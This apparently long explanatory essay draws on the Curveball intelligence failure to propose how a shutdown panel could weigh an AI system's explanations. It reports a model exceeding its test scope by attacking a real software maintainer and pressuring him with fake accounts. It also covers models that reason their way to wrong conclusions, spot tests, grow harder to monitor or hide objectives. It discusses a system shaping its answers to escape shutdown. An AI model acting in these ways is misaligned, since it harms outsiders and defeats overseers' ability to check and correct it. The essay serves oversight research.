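| WINPAC's analysts | The specialists who judge the answers | They can run their own tests on the system |
| Powell and other senior officials | The shutdown panel | The panel decides what happens to the source itself |
| Satellite pictures, personnel file and travel records | Logs, training data and the system's internal workings | Investigators may hold most of this from the start |

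The panel's power over an AI system gives the system different incentives from Curveball's. Curveball needed to impress only the Germans, who could grant him asylum, and he probably had no idea how heavily officials in Washington were relying on his story. An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown would need to persuade people it never met. If it knew how the arrangement worked, it would have a reason to give answers that would remain persuasive when summarized.

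The system may also be telling the truth, just as the Iraqi sources were when American officers dismissed their denials. If an honest system had a good explanation for a suspicious log, it would need interviewers who passed that explanation on fairly and a panel that had not already made up its mind.

### What still gets through a firewall

A firewall keeps a source's persuasive manner from influencing the panel, but Curveball's technical detail was enough to convince Washington on paper. The summaries also left out most of the behaviour that might have raised suspicion.

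The persuasion research suggests that an AI system's words could pass through a firewall in much the same way. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, a typical AI system made about 37 checkable claims. The number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the study's groups in how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed unable to tell when claims were false, because the share of inaccurate claims had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had lied.

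*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier large experiments that also found that factual richness mattered more than tailoring the message to the person. If AI systems persuaded mostly through warmth or flattery, a written summary would remove much of their advantage. But a conscientious note-taker tries hardest to preserve facts, or statements that look like facts.

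A summary would still help by shortening the case. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. But those debaters still shifted opinions by almost ten points. A summary with a dozen well-chosen claims might therefore be less persuasive than the full conversation but still shift a reader's opinion. This is an inference from live conversations, since nobody in these experiments read a third person's summary of what an AI system had said.

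Short summaries can also accumulate, as the reports on Curveball did. A panel that asked for one every week could end up with as many claims as it would have heard in one long conversation.

The firewall does not protect the interviewers. They hear every argument in full, perhaps for weeks, and the panel then relies on their judgement. They might also grow too fond of the system, as Curveball's case officer may have grown too fond of him, though the evidence on AI systems is thin. During the first four weeks of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, before any covert persuasion began, people's average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. But these people were planning trips and checking facts, not investigating the chatbot for deception.

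### What interviewers can do that the BND could not

Interviewers can return an AI system to its state before an interview and question it again. Curveball, by contrast, remembered what he had already told the BND and had months to improve his story. If an officer suggested a detail to him, nobody could later find out what he would have said without the suggestion. With an AI system, interviewers can ask the question with and without the suggestion and compare the answers.

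The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this method to investigate a serious incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5, a model built by the American company Anthropic, a hacking exercise to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs.

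The investigators wanted to know whether the model had attacked because it believed the project's maintainer was an invented character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before it submitted the code. On long tasks, such a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The investigators added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person. They then let the model carry on, or asked it directly what it thought of the attack. Responses from the internet were simulated, so nobody was at risk.

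The investigators had a nearly ideal way to ask the model the kind of questions nobody asked Curveball about the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf. They could change one piece of information, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer or behaviour changed. They also had the full transcripts, including the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

Putting the same question to a hundred copies of a model has limited value, because their agreement may show only that training produced the same answer in each of them. The copies are not independent witnesses, just as the allied services that had read the same German summaries were not separate sources on Curveball.

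Investigators can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the system's answers. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, even where the graders' preferences were mistaken, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model.

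Three of the teams discovered the aim. They had access to the training data and to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. That team was roughly in the BND's position, while the others could do something like searching for the personnel file in Baghdad.

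Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The researchers had also planted one specific aim, and the training data contained traces of it. An unintended aim might leave fewer traces. Even so, the result fits the Curveball case, in which records did more than questioning to expose the source.

### Correct answers and bad behaviour

In the AISI investigation, Mythos 5's answers became more accurate as the investigators added evidence, but its behaviour did not improve. After about four additions on average, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it went on to attack in every run the investigators observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

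Curveball's answers were false, and better checking would have revealed that, whereas many of the model's answers were true. An interviewer could have accurately reported that the system understood that the attack would hurt a real person and that it had no permission to carry it out. A panel would find this reassuring, but it would have learned very little about what the system would do when it resumed work.

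Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in three models. Interviewers who ask one question in only one form could therefore miss the mismatch or misjudge its size.

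Mythos 5's answer also depended on when the investigators asked. The further it got into the task, the more likely it was to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a likely form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish the job. For example, the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

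WINPAC's analysts made the same sort of mistake when they decided that the wall must be temporary. They came up with that explanation themselves, whereas an AI system can include an excuse in its account. According to the institute's report, Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a separate incident with Mythos 5 because the model's bad reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

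The investigators suspect that the mismatch arose because training rewarded the model for completing tasks, and because lessons about harm carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work. But they had no detailed information about the training, and much of their evidence was the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how it made its decisions. They have stronger evidence for the mismatch itself, because they could see what the model did.

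### When the system recognises a test

A replay's usefulness depends on whether the system believes the scene is real, and newer models often do not. The institute's team also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so the team could not tell whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. The team left it out of the replays of the July incident because such suspicions made its results too hard to interpret.

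A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much this can weaken a good result. Suppose a panel thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A dangerous system attacks in 60% of the runs it thinks are real, but never when it suspects a test. A safe system never attacks. The interviewers replay the scene ten times and see no attack.

| What a dangerous system would suspect | Chance that it would pass all ten replays | Probability that the system is dangerous, after ten passes |
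|---|---|---|
| It never suspects a test | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| It suspects a test in 90% of runs, each run separately | 54% | 35% |
| There is a 90% chance that something in the shared starting point gives the test away in every run | 90% | 47% |

In the second row, a dangerous system passes a single replay 94% of the time, because it suspects a test in 90% of runs and happens not to attack in 40% of the rest. Its chance of passing all ten replays is 0.94^10, or about 54%. In the bottom row, ten replays provide little more evidence than one, because the same clue reveals them all as tests. The probability that the system is dangerous falls only from 50% to 47%, although someone summarizing the results could truthfully report ten tests and no attacks.

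A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a system that attacks during a replay has shown that it will attack in at least some circumstances, even if it claimed to think the victim was imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence. They point out that Mythos 5 had made the same claim about a real person.

Curveball always knew that the BND was questioning him, so his interviewers could never see how he behaved when he thought nobody was checking, and they did not think they had. In one sense, this left them worse off than someone testing an AI system, who can run realistic simulations. But after a hundred simulations, the tester might well believe that the system had shown its ordinary behaviour, even if it had recognised every one as a test.

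The remaining hope is to look inside the system, where a pretence should be harder to keep up. Researchers can already translate some of a model's internal activity into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand models completely towards uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A panel should therefore not treat an internal examination that finds no sign of deception as proof of the kind Curveball's travel records provided.

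The written reasoning that investigators depended on in July may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops. Interviewers may then have to rely more on what a system tells them, which is the kind of evidence that misled the BND.

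### A barrier the deciders choose

A foreign intelligence service denied the Americans the access to Curveball that they wanted, whereas a shutdown panel's own side would have made the rule that kept it from questioning the AI system directly. The panel could get the complete transcripts or have the interviewers ask a question again in different words, and no foreign service could stop it. This would be the panel's greatest practical advantage over Powell, and the panel would have much less excuse for relying on an unchecked summary.

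But a chosen barrier may also make people less cautious. The CIA officers who tried to reach Curveball knew that the lack of access was a weakness in their case. A panel that adopted a firewall to protect itself could come to see the lack of contact as a strength, and outsiders might trust its decision more because the system had never spoken to the panel. The rule would make the panel harder to charm but would not make the information it received more accurate.

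The panel's side also has to choose the interviewers, and the best-qualified people may have interests of their own, as the BND did. Staff at the company that built an AI system know it best, but a shutdown could cost their employer a lot of money. In the July incident, Anthropic had built the model and AISI had run the test, so both had something at stake. They worked closely together, published separate analyses, and arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, so it could review the case.

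A panel can also suspend its own rule, whereas the Americans could not suspend the BND's. That would be useful if the interviewers disagreed and one more question might settle the matter. But a panel would probably be most tempted to invite the system to the hearing after reading an unusually convincing account of its innocence. If the system wrote its answers with the panel in mind, it may have written them to get that invitation.

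## What should insulated deciders require before they rely on an AI system's word?

After the failure over Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrote rules on how analysts must describe their sources. A shutdown panel could borrow several of them, but the rules mostly cover how analysts present evidence, and Curveball's story also needed testing. The panel would therefore have to add its own requirements, including one for what to do when nobody can test what an AI system says.

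### What the intelligence agencies changed

In one of the 74 recommendations in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the WMD Commission asked the CIA to set common procedures for validating sources across all the agencies. It wanted these to cover information from allied services, and it warned against collectors who act as "passive conduits", which is much how Defense HUMINT had described itself. Having a procedure is not enough, because the CIA already had one and the commission found in *Case Study* that validation sometimes became an exercise in "checking the boxes".

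The commission also wanted readers to be able to check the analysts' work. It recommended that every finished assessment cite its sources, and that readers have access to the underlying reports where security allowed. It proposed an electronic system to flag any assessment that relied on a report the agencies later changed or withdrew. Lawyers had used similar systems for decades in databases such as Lexis and Westlaw.

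By March 2005 the CIA's director was working on standards for linking a false report electronically to its fabrication notice and its recall. Such links might have prevented the mistake with the former Iraqi major, whose report stayed in circulation without the warning that he was a fabricator. The commission was unsure whether the agencies could overcome the technical problems.

The agencies had already made some changes. In September 2004 the CIA began describing its sources more fully, because analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. New procedures for National Intelligence Estimates required the agency that collected a report to verify that its source was reliable.

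In 2004, Congress also required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make a particular person or body responsible for the quality of their analysis. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the office set common standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements. They must also use a fixed scale for probabilities, on which "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. An analyst who thinks colleagues have broken the standards can complain confidentially to an ombuds, usually after trying their own agency's procedures.

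ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* adds that analysts must cite a source each time a judgement depends on it and describe what affects its credibility, such as its access, its motives and whether anyone has validated it. If the October 2002 estimate had met these requirements, readers with the right clearance could have seen how many of the citations on mobile factories led back to one man. But ODNI only "strongly encouraged" what would have helped them most, a summary of which sources matter most and which really corroborate each other.

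It is hard to tell how well such rules protect against another Curveball. ODNI requires each agency to evaluate its own assessments against the standards, and reports findings from its wider reviews to Congress. These evaluations can show whether analysts cite their sources properly, but a properly cited source may still be lying.

The Curveball case gives some reason for doubt. The CIA's operations officers shared warning signs about Curveball with WINPAC's analysts, but the analysts' belief in him "remained unshaken", according to the commission. An ombuds might not have helped either, because an ombuds hears analysts' complaints, and Margaret Henoch and the American doctor worked for the Directorate of Operations.

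### Seven requirements for a shutdown panel

The table lists what a panel behind a firewall should ask for. "Established" means the intelligence agencies already have such a rule, though they didn't write it with AI systems in mind. The other requirements are inferences from this case.

| Requirement | What went wrong with Curveball | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts beside every summary | The CIA was still asking for transcripts weeks before the war | Partly established: analysts should cite the most original source they can use |
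| A way to put questions through the interviewers | Nobody is known to have asked him about the wall before the war | Inference |
| One named person responsible for validation | Defense HUMINT left it to analysts, who could judge only whether his story was plausible | Partly established: the collecting agency must verify sources for national estimates |
| A count of independent lines of evidence | The agencies wrote of "multiple sources" when nearly all the detail came from him | Partly established: ODNI encourages a summary but does not require a count |
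| Dissent in the dissenter's own words | Henoch's objections became "legitimate questions" in a colleague's memorandum | Established for whole agencies, an inference for individuals |
| A record of which decisions rest on which statements | The agencies could not trace which judgements had used his reports | Partly established: analysts must cite sources, and the commission recommended flags |
| A fixed rule for when testing is impossible | The agencies relied on him although the BND refused access | Inference, with a parallel in auditing |

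Few panel members would read thousands of pages of transcript, so each statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from, including the interviewer's question. The panel could then see whether the system volunteered a detail or agreed to one the interviewer suggested. ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources such as phone calls and chats, usually for at least a year. A panel should likewise have the interviewers save the exact version of the model and the state in which each interview began, so that someone else can repeat the interview.

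The interviewers should ask each of the panel's questions exactly as written and then reworded in several ways, because an AI system's answer can depend on the wording. They should return the answers word for word. The panel should also write down in advance which answer would change its mind, something WINPAC's analysts never did with the wall.

Deciders should require validation by someone other than the interviewer who knows the system best or the specialist who found its answers plausible. This person would check whether the system had access to the information behind its claims, what it stands to gain from making them, and what independent evidence supports them.

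Two pieces of evidence count separately only if one could be wrong without making the other wrong. *Case Study* stressed the difference between "corroboration" and "repetition", and copies of an AI system that give the same answer are only repeating it. A log that the system could have edited adds nothing to the system's word.

Agencies that disagree with a National Intelligence Estimate may write their own dissent, and some did in October 2002. Henoch had no such right, because the CIA took part as a single agency and its view was WINPAC's. A panel should give that right to individual interviewers and specialists, and nobody should edit their dissents. Otherwise the panel might not hear of a dispute. Some senior policymakers told the commission they had waited weeks for answers because analysts were reluctant to admit they disagreed.

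A record of past decisions becomes useful when a statement turns out to be false. Suppose the panel let a system resume work in March partly because of its statement that it could not reach the internet, and investigators learn in June that it could. The panel should be able to find and reopen every decision in which it relied on that statement.

The panel should adopt its rule for untestable claims before any incident, while it has no particular system in mind. Auditors already have something similar. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors need a minimum amount of access to give reasonable assurance, and can offer only limited assurance with less. The panel's rule could be that an untested explanation is never enough to end a pause.

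The rule also needs a deadline, and ODNI's exception for emergencies is a possible model. Agencies may issue an urgent assessment without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A panel could similarly pause a system at once and commit to reviewing the pause by a fixed date.

### What access do outside evaluators get?

These requirements are useful only if the people who question the system have enough access to it. The experience of outside evaluators, who test AI models for companies and governments, suggests that a panel could not assume such access.

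Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators could often only send a model messages and read its replies. In the auditing experiment on hidden aims, the one team that failed had only this kind of access. Evaluators also received little technical information and had only days to work. Apollo Research, a safety lab, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

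Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. The paper also recommends giving evaluators full transcripts of a company's own tests in some cases, because these can show whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers still decided how much access to give, though government institutes and a few non-profit groups had sometimes received more.

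Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need to see inside models because a deceptive system might recognise a test. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added that testing a finished model just before release comes too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company is using the model internally. Apollo wants to do this embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its argument about recognised tests fits AISI's experience with newer models.

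Outside evaluators gained better access to AI systems during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluation group METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also told METR how they monitored the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the published findings, although some earlier agreements had given them that right.

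Each company could also leave the project without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information, and could remove that information from the report. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its choices, including which removals it disputed. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

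In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

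These evaluators now get far more than the BND gave the CIA, but mostly because companies choose to give it. A panel inside a company might be able to order its colleagues to cooperate. A panel at a regulator would need a legal or contractual right to the transcripts and the model, and it should get this right before an incident, when the company has less to hide. Access would still be only a start. The BND had sole access to Curveball for twenty months and never settled whether he was lying. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

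### An example of a decision to pause

An example with invented numbers shows how much an explanation should count before and after somebody tests it. Suppose part of an AI system's activity log is missing, and the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that the system deleted it to hide something. The system says a scheduled clean-up program removed the entries.

The panel first needs to know how sure it must be before it lets the system continue. Suppose pausing an innocent system does 1 unit of harm, letting a guilty one continue does 20, and correct decisions do none. If the chance of misconduct is p, the expected harm is 20p from continuing and 1 − p from pausing. Pausing does less expected harm when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1 in 21, about 5%.

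A 20% chance that the system is guilty means odds of 1 to 4. If an innocent system would be twice as likely as a guilty one to offer an explanation this good, the explanation halves those odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. The expected loss would then be 2.2 from continuing and 0.9 from pausing, so the panel should still pause.

The ratio of 2 to 1 may be too high. A capable system that had deleted the entries could probably think of an innocent reason easily. If guilty systems gave explanations this good as often as innocent ones did, the explanation would provide no evidence, and the chance would stay at 20%.

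Continuing is justified only if the evidence lowers the odds of guilt from 1:4 to below 1:20. The explanation and the test result together must therefore be more than five times as likely if the system is innocent as if it is guilty. The explanation is twice as likely if the system is innocent, so the test result must be more than two and a half times as likely.

Suppose an innocent system's explanation would pass the test 90% of the time, and would otherwise fail because records are sometimes incomplete. The test is then strong enough only if a guilty system giving the same explanation would pass less than 36% of the time. The table compares a weak test, which the guilty system would pass 60% of the time, with a strong one, which it would pass 20% of the time.

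| What the panel has | Odds of misconduct | Probability | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing entries alone | 1 to 4 | 20% | Pause |
| An untested explanation | 1 to 8 | 11% | Pause |
| An explanation that passed the weak test | 1 to 12 | 8% | Pause |
| An explanation that passed the strong test | 1 to 36 | 3% | Continue |
| An explanation that failed the strong test | 1 to 1 | 50% | Pause |

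The strength of a test depends mainly on whether a guilty system could have known the result in advance. Investigators might check the clean-up program's timetable and find that it ran that night. If the system could read the timetable, this would be a weak test, because the system could have picked an excuse to match. Curveball's correct details were weak evidence for the same reason. A stronger test would be to check the program's own list of deleted files, if that list was stored where the system could not read or change it.

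Asking the system to explain itself again would be a very weak test. A deceptive system could repeat its story about as well as an honest one, so a second fluent answer should hardly change the deciders' estimate of whether the system is honest.

### Would transcripts and questions let the system back in?

A firewall is meant to keep a persuasive system away from the panel, and giving the panel full transcripts would undo some of that protection. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems seemed to change people's minds mainly by making many factual claims, and a panel that read the full transcripts would see every claim the system had made to the interviewers.

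The panel can reduce this risk by starting with the summary and opening only the passages that bear on a disputed point. The person responsible for validation, who should have no vote, would read the rest. But whoever chooses the passages gains some of the power that the BND had over its summaries, so panel members must be free to open any part of the record.

A passage in a transcript could still wrongly persuade a member, but that risk seems worth taking because the others can read the passage and check its claims against the logs. A misleading summary could persuade all of them, and they may never find out what the interviewers left out.

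Questions are a more direct route, because a system that knows the panel is asking can tailor its answer to the panel. Questions also reveal what the panel is unsure about, so the interviewers could lose the advantage that the CIA officer had in Pullach. Interviewers could protect this advantage by mixing the panel's questions with their own and not saying who wrote them. Afterwards, they could return the system to its earlier state.

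The panel should also limit the length of the answers and the number of rounds, and ask only about things that someone can check. It could ask "Which program deleted the file, and when?" because investigators can look up the answer. It should avoid questions like "Why should we believe you?", which invite the kind of speech the firewall was built to keep out.

### What if the interviewers grow attached to the system?

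Interviewers who like an AI system could weaken most of these requirements, because they would ask gentler questions and see less reason to dissent. The evidence for this kind of attachment, from Curveball's case officer and from chatbot users, is limited.

A second team would be a sensible precaution anyway. It could start from the same saved state of the system and work without the first team's notes, and the panel could compare the two sets of answers. The commission recommended something similar for analysts, with groups "licensed to be troublesome" arguing against the accepted view.

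A second team from the same company would not help much if both teams feared losing their jobs or their access. The evidence for this danger is stronger than the Curveball case's evidence for attachment, because METR described in its account of its pilot how its own dependence on the companies had affected its work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A panel should apply at least that standard to its interviewers and ask them to list anything they left out to keep the company's cooperation.

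### What if pausing costs more than the example assumes?

Pausing an AI system that helps run a hospital or defend a computer network could do much more than 1 unit of harm, against 20 for missed misconduct. With the system's untested explanation, the chance of misconduct is 11%, and the panel should pause only if a mistaken pause would do less than 2.5 units of harm. Without the explanation, the chance is 20%, and the panel should pause if the harm would be less than 5 units.

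If the harm from a mistaken pause is between 2.5 and 5, the system's untested explanation therefore decides whether the panel pauses it. A guilty system would gain most from a good story in this range, and the panel would be relying heavily on its guess that such a story favours innocence by 2 to 1. This is the best argument for a fixed rule that gives untested explanations no weight. Under that rule, the panel would sometimes do serious harm by pausing an innocent system, but no system could avoid a pause by giving an explanation the panel couldn't test.

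Frequent mistaken pauses would also be hard to defend, even if pausing was the right decision given the risk. If 20 of 100 such incidents were real misconduct, a panel that paused after every incident would make about 80 mistaken pauses. With the costs in the original example, those pauses would cost a total of 80, while letting the system continue every time would cost about 400. But a company would see four mistaken pauses for every one that caught real misconduct, and might press the panel to trust the system more.

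Quick tests would reduce the loss. Suppose a pause just long enough to run the strong test causes a tenth as much loss as a full one, and the system resumes work if its explanation passes. The average loss per incident, once the system has given its explanation, then falls from about 0.9 to 0.6. Most of the remaining loss comes from guilty systems that pass the test, so a better test would reduce it more than a shorter pause would.

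When no test is possible and a full pause would do serious harm, the panel could restrict the system. For example, it might let the system keep advising hospital staff but stop it from changing records. This would reduce the damage if the system's explanation was false, though it would not make the explanation more believable.
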